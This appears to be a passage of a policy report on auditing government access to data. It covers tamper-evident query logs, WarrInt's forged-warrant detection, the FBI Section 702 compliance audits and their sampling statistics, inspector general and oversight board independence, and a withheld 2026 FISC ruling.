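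The cloud operator holding the data need not learn which record the investigator has opened. This keeps an investigation secret from the operator's staff, but it also weakens a safeguard, because an operator that doesn't know which customer an order concerns can't object that the order is too broad or names the wrong company. The system also allows an official to take the court's role. For a national security letter, which the FBI issues without a judge, the summary suggests using a senior FBI official in that role. The published record would then show approval by someone inside the FBI rather than by anyone independent.

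Kroll and colleagues tested one of their more advanced versions and found it "reasonably fast even for data sets of national scope." Princeton CITP gives no timings in its summary, so the version's speed is hard to compare with that of the 2018 ledger.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) applies a similar idea to encrypted messages. Some governments want a way to read messages that only the sender and recipient can normally decrypt. Someone who stole or misused the government's key to such a system could read everyone's messages without leaving a trace. To read a message in this design, investigators need the key and must also put a warrant on a public ledger. The public can then see that the government used its access, even if the ledger does not name the target.

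This work is theoretical and offers mathematical proofs, not measured running times. The simpler version lets investigators read only messages that people encrypt after the warrant takes effect. A more powerful version also covers older messages, but it relies on extractable witness encryption, which had no practical implementation in 2021. Investigators seeking a cloud customer's records usually want old ones, so they would need the more powerful version.

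A more basic problem with using the design for customer records is that it depends on messages being unreadable to everyone between the sender and the recipient. A cloud operator has to read its own billing and ownership records to run its business, so its staff could always bypass the cryptography by giving an official a readable copy. Kroll's system has the same weakness if the company cooperates in secret.

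### Forged orders and paper courts

All these designs assume that courts and companies can exchange exact digital documents. Ukani, Greer and colleagues (2026), in *WarrInt*, interviewed judges, clerks, agents and companies' legal staff and found that US federal courts often cannot. Some judges print a warrant, sign it in ink and have it scanned. Clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed. A standard digital signature covers the exact contents of a file, so any of these harmless changes would invalidate it. Several of the 94 federal court districts now keep sealed documents on paper because of worries about computer security.

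A provider also can't call the court to check whether a sealed order is real, because clerks aren't allowed to discuss it. Criminals have exploited this. In September 2023 Verizon accepted a fake search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Online sellers have offered to impersonate police officers for $100 to $250. A company's legal staff typically spend less than ten minutes reviewing an order. A forger can change the target of a genuine warrant with ordinary PDF software.

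WarrInt is a prototype that helps a company's staff check whether someone has altered an order since a judge authorized it. Its designers required the check to work on orders that had been printed, faxed and scanned, and to show staff which part may have changed. In Ukani and colleagues' tests on real and modified documents, it identified every attempted forgery. It does not protect against an agent who lies to a judge to get a genuine warrant.

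WarrInt is less ambitious than the 2018 ledger because it gives the public no evidence. But it would probably be easier for courts to adopt, since each district could start using it separately and keep its existing forms. The ledger's measured overhead is mostly computing, which is easy to supply. Persuading courts to change how they handle documents is likely to be much harder.

### When nobody writes the entry

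Cryptography can protect existing log entries, but it can't ensure that every search is logged. If the FBI had kept its query log in a Merkle tree, searches made through its unlogged participants filter would still have left no record, and every proof of the log's integrity would have been valid. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume for most of their analysis that people record events correctly. A tamper-evident log also preserves any reason an analyst invents for a search, so a human auditor still has to notice that the reason is false.

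One remedy is to log searches at a point the data must pass through. An earlier wiretapping design, which Frankle and colleagues describe, encrypts a duplicate of everything the police intercept so that only courts and other auditors can open it. The auditors can compare the duplicates with the police's own records. If an official fails to log a wiretap, someone else still has a copy of the intercepted calls. A customer database could similarly write a log entry before it returns any result. This would record searches made through new buttons and filters that nobody had thought to classify as queries, but it would not detect someone copying the underlying files.

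A second remedy is to compare the agency's log with the provider's. Suppose an export-control agency logs 400 demands to a cloud provider in a quarter, and the provider's log shows that it released records 403 times. An inspector general could match the two lists by order number, date and customer to find the three releases that the agency did not log. The agency may have filed its paperwork late, criminals may have forged the orders, or an official may have wanted to hide the demands. The inspector general should also compare how many records each side listed for each demand, since the provider may have released more than the order allowed.

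Each side should send the root of its log to the inspector general before either sees the other's list. Otherwise, an official who learned about the three extra releases could add entries for them and claim the entries had always been there. If the inspector general already had the root, the agency could still add the entries, but everyone could see that it had added them late.

Comparing the two logs gives both the agency and the company a reason to be honest. If an agency sends a company one request and logs a different one, the company can report it to the judge, and a company that stays silent risks looking complicit. But if they agree to hide a demand, both can omit it or make matching false entries, and the comparison won't reveal it. Frankle and colleagues would leave this problem to trial judges, who could reject evidence that has no record on the ledger. That might deter police who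 need evidence for a prosecution, but it would do little about most intelligence searches.

Comparing logs also stops working once the agency has its own copy of the records. Officials can search that copy any number of times, and the two logs will still match because both contain only the original demand and release.

The most direct solution is to leave the records with the provider and make officials query them there. The provider then logs every query, so an inspector general can keep comparing its log with the agency's. In 2014 the White House reportedly planned this arrangement for the NSA's program of collecting Americans' phone records, and Kroll and colleagues released their design during the debate about that plan. However, the provider's staff could see whom the government is investigating. Kroll's system could hide the names while still leaving a public record of each order, but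 the provider would then lose its chance to object.

Some agencies will need their own copy, for example because a license application has to stay on file. A separate body, such as a court or an inspector general's office, could then hold the keys to the encrypted files and release a key only after recording the request. Two organizations would again have records of each access. But this works best for opening one known customer's file. A search for a pattern, with no customer named, has to cover all the files, so the key holder would need to run the search itself or let the analyst unlock the whole database.

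## Compliance audits of logged queries

Protecting a log from tampering does little good unless somebody reads it. From April 2024, the Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing checked every search that the FBI labeled a U.S. person query. The FBI had set up the auditing office in 2020 to check its own staff. Both offices found that nearly all of the searches complied with the rules.

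### From the log to the court

Suppose an FBI agent searches Section 702 data for the email address of a California chip broker who has been writing to a target in Shanghai. The next week, the FBI sends the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) the logs from its two Section 702 search systems, including the entry for this search. NSD's lawyers can't open either system, so they rely on the FBI to send complete logs. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) gave them 180 days to check each search.

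The FBI's auditors collect the approval form and pass it to the lawyers, who can compare it with the log entry. If the form allowed a search of messages from one case file but the agent searched all messages, the agent left out a "limiter," a setting that narrows the search.

If the records leave something unclear, the auditors question the agent. For example, they may ask to see the email that the agent cited as the reason for searching for the broker. NSD first checks the FBI auditors' worksheet to see whether they have already asked. If they haven't, NSD emails the agent or the chief lawyer of the agent's office.

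NSD's lawyers then decide whether the agent's facts made it reasonably likely that the search would find foreign intelligence. If they conclude that the search broke the rules, they consult the FBI's national security lawyers and notify the FISC in writing. NSD must report every violation it finds to the court, even those caused by typing errors. The Justice Department also reports the violations to Congress twice a year.

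NSD checks only some of the searches that the FBI labels as not involving a U.S. person. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, NSD planned to visit the four largest field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years. On each visit, it reviews two or three months of searches, sends questionnaires, interviews searchers and their supervisors, and gives the office a written report.

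The FBI's auditors work from their own weekly download. They check whether:

- the right person approved the search
- the search terms and limiters match the approval form
- the search meets all three parts of the query standard
- the U.S. person label is correct
- the searcher sorted, filtered or searched within the results
- the searcher filed the approval form in the FBI's case system on time

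The auditors record a late form as a violation, but nobody reports it to the court because the filing deadline is only an FBI policy. The two offices can therefore count different numbers of violations in the same searches. The FBI's auditors received no logs from the smaller of the two search systems until March 2025, almost a year after they began checking every U.S. person query.

### Results for the first year after RISAA

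The inspector general published NSD's results for searches made between April 20, 2024, and April 20, 2025.

| Searches reviewed | Number | Violations | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search labeled a U.S. person query | 9,089 | 127 | 98.6% |
| Random sample of other searches, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Other searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 | 98.6% |

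Of the 127 violations in U.S. person queries, 68 involved queries that failed the query standard, which 99.3 percent of all the U.S. person queries met. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68 and missing limiters for 13. In the other 18, the searcher had too little evidence to justify the search. The remaining 59 violations involved queries that met the standard but broke another rule. In 49 of them, the searcher had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and 23 of those came in the first two months after RISAA began requiring it.

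The 18 searches without enough evidence most resemble the violations of 2016 to 2021. In most of them, the FBI could not connect the search term to a person under investigation, or that person to a foreign power. For example, an agent might have searched for a phone number without good evidence that it belonged to the broker. The 18 searches were about one in 500 of the U.S. person queries.

One employee, who was searching for spam to mark it as unimportant, committed 43 of the 149 violations in the office reviews. These searches broke the rules because they were not meant to find foreign intelligence, but in September 2024 the FISC approved an exception for searches of this kind.

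Another 64 of the 149 were undermarks, meaning U.S. person queries that staff had labeled as something else. The random sample contained two more. The 66 undermarks made up 0.6 percent of the searches NSD checked in these two reviews, and one employee who was following outdated guidance made 37 of the 66.

The official assessments of these results are all favorable, but all three rely on NSD's judgments and would have repeated its mistake if NSD had been too lenient. The inspector general accepted NSD's legal judgments without rechecking individual searches. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board used the inspector general's figures. (They give the compliance rate as 98.66 percent, but 127 violations in 9,089 searches works out to 98.60.) In March 2025 the FISC considered NSD's finding, from reviews of 17 field offices, that 99.1 percent of searches met the standard.

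NSD has a record of reporting embarrassing violations. But it represents the government before the FISC and asks the court to approve the program each year, which gives it some reason to want good audit results. An outside lawyer could test its judgment by reviewing a few hundred of the searches it found compliant.

### What a sample can detect

If a share p of all searches break the rules and an auditor checks n searches chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

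1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of searches are improper, the chance that all n searches in a random sample are proper is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is improper is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 percent of searches are improper, an auditor must check 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If half a percent are improper, the auditor must check 598 for the same chance.

The table compares those numbers with NSD's random sample of 498.

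| Share of searches that are improper | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 498 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 percent | 598 | 91.8% |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 39% |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 5% |

A sample of this size will almost certainly reveal a common mistake but will probably miss rare abuse. If one search in 10,000 were for somebody's former spouse, NSD would have had only a 5 percent chance of drawing one. This is the best argument for checking every search when the number of searches is small enough.

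The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation. If 1 percent of searches are violations and the auditor recognizes only half of them, the detectable share falls to 0.5 percent and the auditor needs to check 598 searches instead of 299. Invented reasons for a search are probably much harder to spot than typing errors, so even a full review may miss some deliberate abuse.

A sample can also estimate the overall violation rate. NSD found four violations in 498 searches, or 0.8 percent. By the standard exact method, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 2.0 percent, or between one search in 500 and one in 50. This evidence alone therefore can't establish whether these searches broke rules more or less often than the U.S. person queries, which had a violation rate of 1.4 percent.

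The estimate for undermarks is even rougher. Two in 498 is 0.4 percent, with an interval from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent. If the FBI ran a hypothetical 100,000 searches a year that it labeled as not involving a U.S. person, the best estimate would be that 400 were searches for Americans that did not get the full review, but the true number could easily be 50 or 1,400.

The office reviews covered about 21 times as many searches as the random sample, but they are not a random selection from the whole FBI, which matters because a few people commit many of the violations. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 percent of the searches that NSD reviewed broke the rules. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, most of the violations came from one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, and the rate would have been 1.61 percent without that analyst. If the analyst had worked in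 an office that NSD was not visiting, the FBI would have appeared much more careful than it was.

Batch queries can also distort the compliance rate. According to the board's staff, if two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the query standard, all 50 searches count as violations. The rate also counts a misspelled name the same as an unjustified search for a senator, so a table of violations by type is more useful than a single percentage.

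### Searches missing from the rate

NSD checked every logged U.S. person query, so the 98.6 percent figure has no sampling error. But it excludes searches that were never logged, such as those made with the participants filter, which the FBI's main system has included since 2014.

The table below is illustrative because nobody knows how many searches went unlogged. The middle column assumes all of them broke a rule, since the filter skipped the required approval and written reason. The last column assumes 90 percent of them still met the query standard, in line with NSD's view that most of them probably did.

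| Unlogged U.S. person queries (invented) | Share obeying all the rules | Share meeting the query standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 88.8% | 98.3% |
| 5,000 | 63.6% | 96.0% |

With 1,000 unlogged searches, 8,962 out of 10,089 would have obeyed all the rules, which gives the 88.8 percent.

The share of searches that comply with all the rules falls quickly as the number of unlogged searches rises, but the share that meet the query standard barely changes. The audits are therefore reasonably good evidence that most FBI searches had a proper basis, unless the unlogged ones were much worse than NSD believes. They are poor evidence that FBI staff followed the approval and record-keeping rules 98.6 percent of the time.

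FBI staff can also read Section 702 messages without running a query. The Justice Department told the board's staff of anecdotal evidence that some employees now go through the data by hand instead of searching it. The department was concerned that this wastes time. The practice could also weaken oversight, because an agent who finds an American's name by scrolling through a target's messages leaves no entry in the query log for auditors to check.

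Auditors who examine one search at a time can also miss a change in the overall pattern. The FBI ran 227 sensitive queries, meaning searches about political, media or religious figures and organizations, in the year ending November 2024, and 839 the next year. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied the reason for the increase, but that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules were likely causes. Both are plausible, but someone would have to compare whom the FBI searched for from year to year to notice a growing interest in one party's politicians.

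### The FBI's internal auditors

The Office of Internal Auditing has few staff for its workload. During the inspector general's review, the unit that audits searches had three FBI employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. The office had found candidates for some of the FBI jobs, but a federal hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped it from hiring them. The contract for the outside auditors was due to end in 2026. In April 2026 the oversight board's staff counted seven auditors and reported that staffing had not changed.

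The office has also lost status. When Attorney General William Barr authorized it in 2020, he specified that an assistant director should lead it. In March 2025 the FBI told the staff that the office would move into the Inspection Division and no longer have its own assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The remaining staff said their mission had not changed, but the person in charge now has less standing to challenge the head of a field office.

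Before RISAA, the office audited samples of searches and found that 82 percent of 2,159 searches made between April 2020 and March 2021 met the query standard, compared with 96 percent of 558 searches made between July 2021 and March 2022. Both samples included searches of other FISA data. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, NSD thought that the office applied the standard better in its second audit, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to more accurate auditing.

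The office now spends much of its time checking the same searches that NSD checks. In the year after RISAA, there were about 175 U.S. person queries a week, which six people could check alongside other work. At the FBI's 2022 level, there would be about 2,300 a week. The office has also had to audit the FBI's applications for individual wiretaps and its choice of Section 702 targets.

RISAA allowed the Justice Department's full review to end early if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. The inspector general advised against relying on that process and recommended that NSD keep checking every U.S. person query. NSD is independent of the FBI, must report violations to the court anyway, and already reviews all the U.S. person queries that the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center identify. NSD officials said that the FBI's auditors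 lacked the expertise to decide alone what the government must report. The auditors have no lawyer of their own and must consult the FBI's national security lawyers.

The inspector general suggested that the FBI's auditors avoid duplication by working on samples or on matters that NSD does not cover. But duplicate audits can be useful if the two offices work separately, because comparing their results shows roughly how much both have missed.

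Suppose NSD finds 100 violations, the FBI's auditors find 80, and 72 appear on both lists. NSD found 72 of the FBI auditors' 80, or 90 percent. If it finds all violations at that rate, its 100 are 90 percent of a total of about 111. The two lists together contain 108, which leaves about three that neither found. The real number of missed violations would probably be higher, since a violation that is hard for one auditor to spot is usually hard for the other.

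Nobody can do this calculation with the existing audits. The FBI's auditors keep their results in a spreadsheet that they continually update, and they have published no final report on the full review. The two offices can also influence each other's conclusions. They could fix this with little extra work by choosing a few hundred searches a year and having each office judge them before seeing the other's answers.

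### Automated checks

The FBI's auditors hired a contractor to build two dashboards, Query Navigator and a version for the chief lawyer of each field office. The FBI introduced both shortly after RISAA became law. They show recent searches, though only after the searches have happened, and can produce reports. A field office's lawyer can therefore notice an employee who repeatedly forgets limiters without waiting for NSD's next visit.

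The Query Assistant rates the risk of a search before it is run. If a user labels a search as foreign but enters a US phone number, passport number or Social Security number, the tool asks the user to confirm the label. It also compares the search with past violations that NSD has reported to the court. The developers were also working on getting it to recognize typing errors. The FBI planned to release it in August 2025, so the inspector general could not assess how well it worked.

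Automatically copying the approved terms and limiters into the search could have prevented nearly all of the first year's 50 typing errors and missing limiters. The 18 searches without enough evidence are harder to prevent. Software could flag a reason that mentions no foreign connection, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether the facts were strong enough.

RISAA required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to study whether the FBI could monitor compliance in close to real time. ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to do so within a year, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The FBI plans to replace its aging main search system but had set no firm date when the inspector general asked.

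Faster monitoring would mainly limit how often someone repeats a mistake. The employee with outdated guidance made 37 undermarks, and an alert after the first few might have prevented most of the others. Faster monitoring would help less with a single deliberate search, because the searcher would already have read the results by the time the alert arrived.

### After the audit requirement expired

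The requirement that the Justice Department audit every U.S. person query ended on April 20, 2026, at the latest. Congress kept Section 702 in force until June 12 through short extensions. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that the House approved the last one by 261 votes to 111. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026) describes that law as extending "the authorities of title VII," the part of FISA that contains Section 702. RISAA gave the audit requirement its own end date, so the extension probably did not prolong it.

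NSD was still auditing the searches every week when the oversight board's staff published their report on April 2. NSD has good reasons to continue the audits, including its duty to report violations and the inspector general's advice. In September 2025 the FBI's general counsel, Samuel Ramer, wrote that the bureau would "continue to work closely with NSD to review all FBI U.S. person queries."

No one has publicly confirmed since April that the full review continues. Ramer's letter commits the FBI to cooperate, but it can't commit NSD to assign lawyers to the review. NSD has also said that it may change its plans for visiting field offices, depending on staffing and other demands. NSD finds most undermarks on those visits, so cutting them could make the FBI's record look better even as more searches for Americans go unchecked.

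If Congress restores Section 702 by changing only the program's expiration date, the audit requirement may stay expired. To bring it back, lawmakers would need to give the requirement a new end date or make it permanent. They could also require a minimum random sample of searches with the other label, which RISAA did not require.

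## Inspectors general, courts and oversight boards

The FBI's auditors and the lawyers of the National Security Division (NSD) work for the Attorney General, who also asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to approve Section 702 collection each year. More independent reviewers can check the auditors' and lawyers' conclusions. But in 2025 President Trump dismissed many inspectors general and most members of an oversight board, and in 2026 the administration missed a deadline for publishing a FISC ruling that went against it.

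### Powers and appointments

An internal auditor can find a violation and report it to a superior. Outside reviewers can do more.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | The President, with Senate approval | The President, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | See department records, make employees answer questions, subpoena documents from outsiders, publish reports |
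| FISC judges | The Chief Justice, who picks sitting federal judges for up to seven years | Congress, by impeachment | Refuse to approve the yearly rules, order changes and explanations |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (five members) | The President, with Senate approval, for six years | The President, though former members dispute this in court | See agency records, publish findings, advise |
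| Congressional committees | Each chamber | Each chamber | Subpoena documents and witnesses, propose new laws, oppose renewal |

Only the court can block the FBI's search rules directly. Congress can change the law, but it needs a majority in both chambers and usually the President's signature. The inspector general and the oversight board can only recommend changes.

The Attorney General can also stop an inquiry by the inspector general that needs sensitive intelligence information, but must explain the decision in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress.

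The FISC has no investigators and normally hears only the government's side. RISAA partly addressed this by requiring outside experts, called amici, to take part in every yearly review of Section 702. It also gave some members of Congress limited access to the court's hearings.

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, also reviewed Section 702 and found in 2023 that it posed no danger to civil liberties, provided that the agencies had the right culture, procedures and oversight. But the board advises the President, so it is less independent than the other reviewers.

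### The inspector general's 2025 review

RISAA gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General 545 days to review the FBI's searches and report to Congress. The office had reviewed the FBI's use of Section 702 once before, in 2012. To judge how the FBI was performing under the new rules, the office looked only at the first year after they took effect, which ended on April 20, 2025.

Investigators read court opinions, audits, approval forms and internal FBI messages, and watched the FBI demonstrate its search systems. They also interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the Justice Department, including some lawyers, auditors or technology staff. The interviews reached fewer than 2 percent of the 1,500 or more people who searched Section 702 data that year. This evidence is enough to learn how the process works, but not to estimate how many agents share a particular view.

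The investigators accepted NSD's decisions about individual searches without rechecking them, reasoning that NSD's lawyers are the department's experts and had reported many of the earlier violations.

The same office has checked the FBI's work more directly in the past. In March 2020 it reported that it had compared 25 applications for individual FISA surveillance with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them. The Justice Department later told the FISC that it considered only two of the errors material, so the finding probably made the problem look worse than it was. Still, Congress and the court could compare two independent judgments of those applications, whereas they have only NSD's judgment of the searches made after RISAA.

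The inspector general also considered the design of the FBI's main search system outside the review's scope. The published report describes the unlogged participants filter that NSD had found and witnesses' complaints about the system's age. Five months later, the FISC objected to filters that several agencies were using.

The investigators interviewed Paul Abbate while he still worked for the FBI, but his successor as Deputy Director, Dan Bongino, declined an interview. The decision not to compel Bongino was defensible, since he had held the job for only about a month of the review period, but it left a gap. The FBI's searches about political, media and religious figures more than tripled in the year ending November 2025, and the review period ended more than seven months before that year did. Bongino has since left the FBI, and the inspector general generally can't compel former employees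 to testify.

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches for Americans on a wide scale. But after only one year of data, the office would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past." It made four recommendations:

1. The FBI should study the risks with NSD before letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve U.S. person queries.
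2. NSD should keep checking every U.S. person query, even after the legal requirement expires.
3. The FBI's auditors should complement NSD's checks instead of repeating them.
4. The FBI should record every request for the Deputy Director's approval of a sensitive search, including requests that the Deputy Director does not approve.

The FBI refused to adopt the fourth recommendation, arguing that the extra work would not protect anyone's privacy because only approved requests lead to searches. The inspector general suggested a simple spreadsheet and replied that Congress had considered these searches sensitive enough to require the Deputy Director's personal approval and to keep political appointees out of the decision. A full record of requests would help show whether the FBI applied its standards consistently.

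The inspector general cannot make the recommendation binding. The FISC could require the record when it next reviews the FBI's query rules, or Congress could require it by law.

### The dismissed inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each dismissal that the law required.

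Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, reasoning that the President could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. On this view, the law guarantees Congress a warning and an explanation but does little to protect an inspector general's job.

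Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, was not among those dismissed, but he left in mid-2025 for the equivalent post at the Federal Reserve. William Blier was acting head of the office by the time the FBI replied to the draft review in September.

The dismissals do not appear to have softened the review, which criticized the understaffing of the FBI's audit office and publicly disagreed with the FBI about the Deputy Director's records. But an inspector general deciding how hard to press the FBI now knows that a court may find a dismissal illegal and still let it stand.

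### How the court changed the FBI's practices

The FISC learned of most of the FBI's violations from the government's own reports, but the inspector general's history of the reforms shows that the court's opinions led to many of the main ones.

| FISC opinion | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2018: the FBI's rules, as staff carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment | The government appealed and lost. In 2019 it began requiring written reasons for U.S. person queries. |
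| November 2020: improper searches seemed more widespread than the court had believed | In April 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland cited the opinion and told the FBI to fix systemic errors. That summer the FBI stopped including Section 702 data by default and began requiring lawyers to approve large batches. |
| September 2021: the problems were "substantial and persistent," and choosing a reason from a menu might not be enough | The FBI required staff to type their reasons from that fall. In November the government issued detailed guidance on the query standard. |

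The court ordered only some of these changes. The Justice Department's leaders chose the new default, which probably did more than any other reform to reduce accidental searches. But NSD's lawyers could not settle their argument with the FBI over what the query standard meant, whereas the court could, because the program can't continue for long without its approval.

It is hard for the court to refuse approval altogether, because that would stop collection on hundreds of thousands of foreign targets over how FBI staff search a small part of the data. The court has therefore tended to approve another year of collection while demanding corrections, some of which took years.

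The court also can't correct a violation it doesn't know about. The FBI's participants filter dated from 2014, and the court approved the program repeatedly before NSD told it about the filter in 2024. The amici may notice legal problems the government's lawyers have missed, but they too depend largely on what the government discloses about its software.

### The oversight board after the 2025 removals

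Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check that counterterrorism programs protect privacy. No more than three of its five members can belong to the same party, and it needs three for a quorum. The board can't give agencies orders, but Congress later wrote several recommendations from its 2023 report on Section 702 into RISAA.

The board's members split over that report's most important recommendation, which was to require the FISC's approval for the government's searches for Americans' information. The three Democratic appointees, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, supported it. Beth Williams and another Republican appointee disagreed.

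In January 2025 the White House asked Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc to resign and then removed them. One seat was already vacant, so Williams was the only member left, and the board could no longer vote.

LeBlanc and Felten, who had helped design the sealed-order system for court-approved searches in 2014, sued over their removal. The law governing the board does not specify whether the President needs a reason to remove a member. An earlier version had members serve at the President's pleasure, but Congress dropped that wording in 2007 when it made the board an independent agency. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the removals unlawful, partly because a board whose members the President could dismiss at will could not do the independent work Congress had given it. The government argued that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. In July an appeals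 court suspended Walton's order while the government appealed. Neither man was on the board in April 2026, when its staff published their report on Section 702.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published that report under a policy the board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. The full board had approved the project that December, a month before the removals. The report lists Williams as the only member.

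The staff looked only at changes since 2023. They concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence and had "robust" privacy protections. In their view, RISAA's reforms had so far helped both privacy and compliance, though it was too early to evaluate them fully. Using the government's own assessments, they reported that at least 99.82 percent of the NSA's targeting decisions and 99.96 percent of the FBI's had followed the rules from 2021 to 2024. The staff also confirmed that the agencies had not resumed collecting messages that merely mention a target, a practice that RISAA bans.

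Like some FBI and NSD officials, the staff worried that FBI employees might be skipping useful searches. The staff also thought the government might be checking too few foreign travelers against Section 702 data to meet Congress's aims. RISAA requires at least one agency's rules to allow such checks on every foreigner who applies to travel to the United States, but does not require the agency to check them all.

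The report is useful for facts that the government had not explained elsewhere, such as the rise in sensitive searches, but it is much weaker as an independent assessment of the program. The three members who had favored court approval were gone, and the remaining member had opposed it. Even if the staff were fair, no one on the board could write a dissent. The staff also relied on the FISC's favorable opinion of March 2025 as evidence that the reforms were working. The court had issued its ruling on filters 16 days before the report came out, but the Justice Department did not deliver it to Congress until April.

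### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

The FISC can't declassify its own opinions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) does that, and it must publish opinions containing significant legal interpretations within 180 days, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). ODNI released the court's March 18, 2025, opinion with redactions on September 12, two days before the deadline (ODNI, 2025). The government missed the September 13, 2026, deadline for publishing the court's March 17 ruling.

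Some senators had wanted the ruling earlier, so that they could debate it before voting on Section 702. On April 30, the day the law was due to expire, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a three-week extension that would also have required declassification, according to the Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026). Congress passed a 45-day extension instead. The Intercept (2026) reports that, as a concession to Wyden, Senate Intelligence Committee leaders Tom Cotton and Mark Warner agreed to ask the administration to release the ruling within 15 days.

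Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported on May 16 that the period had passed without a release. In June, Wyden proposed another short extension with some transparency measures. Cotton blocked it, and Section 702 expired, according to *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026) from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

The administration had said it would publish the ruling. In July Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify it by the 180-day deadline. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence this summer, said more cautiously before his confirmation that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" it. Both statements appear in VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling*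 (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired.

In a letter that became public on October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They asked Clayton and Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6. If the administration ignored this "simple statutory directive," they wrote, Congress had little reason to trust it to obey Section 702's other limits. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer Wired's questions.

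The government has given little public explanation for missing the deadline. It might prefer to wait for the result of its appeal against the ruling's limits on filters. It published the critical opinion of October 2018 only a year later, after losing its appeal, but the 180-day deadline did not exist then. The government might also argue that the 180 days should run from the start of the declassification review, not from the date of the ruling. But in their request, which appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Cotton and Warner described the review as already under way at the end of April. Even counting from then, the time ran out in late October.

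Some details of the filters may need to stay secret because they could reveal how analysts work. That is a reason to black out passages, as ODNI did in 2025. It would justify withholding the whole ruling only if nothing meaningful could be released without those details, which seems unlikely because the administration has already given Congress unclassified talking points about the ruling.

In October, the privacy group EPIC asked ODNI for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act. ODNI failed to respond, and EPIC sued on November 24 in the federal district court in Washington. A judge can set a timetable and make the government justify what it withholds, but the Act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to the government's claims about national security.

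Another lawsuit suggests what EPIC can expect. On March 18, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the same court ordered the Justice Department to hand over Section 702 violation records to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The FBI had until April 10 to process 28 pages, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which calls the case "long-running." EPIC's case could move faster because it seeks a single ruling that officials should already have reviewed. But the government normally has 30 days to answer such a lawsuit, and Congress may vote on renewing Section 702 before that deadline.

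The ruling was still secret on November 28, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). Members of Congress can read it in classified form. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read it, told colleagues in June that it would change how they saw "the role of FISA and the rights of Americans," but he cannot tell voters what it contains. Intelligence agencies' fact sheets from March give a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the FBI's searches for Americans and do not mention the court's findings.

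The officials who missed the deadline face no obvious penalty, but Congress can refuse to restore Section 702 until they publish the ruling. In October, Demand Progress and 22 other groups urged congressional leaders to do so. Collection can continue until March 2027 under the withheld ruling, however, which weakens the threat.

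## Official searches of phone and bank customer records

The systems officials use to search phone and bank customer records are a closer precedent for searches of cloud customer records than Section 702 is. Section 702 searches return people's messages, whereas an official searching cloud customer records would more often want to know who a customer is, who owns it and how it pays. Police and tax officials have long asked phone companies and banks for the same kind of information. Some of the systems they use hide each search from the company whose customer it concerns, while others require the company to provide the information.

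### German look-ups that companies cannot see

German phone companies must keep a file of their customers' names, addresses, birth dates and phone numbers. The Federal Network Agency, the telecom regulator, can search these files automatically. An investigator sends the agency a name or a number, and the regulator's computers search the companies' files and return any matches. The law requires the companies to set up the connection so that they can't notice the searches.

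More than 100 authorities can use the system. In 2013 they identified nearly seven million holders of phone and email accounts, or about one every five seconds, according to *Automatisiertes Auskunftsverfahren*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The figure comes from the regulator's annual report.

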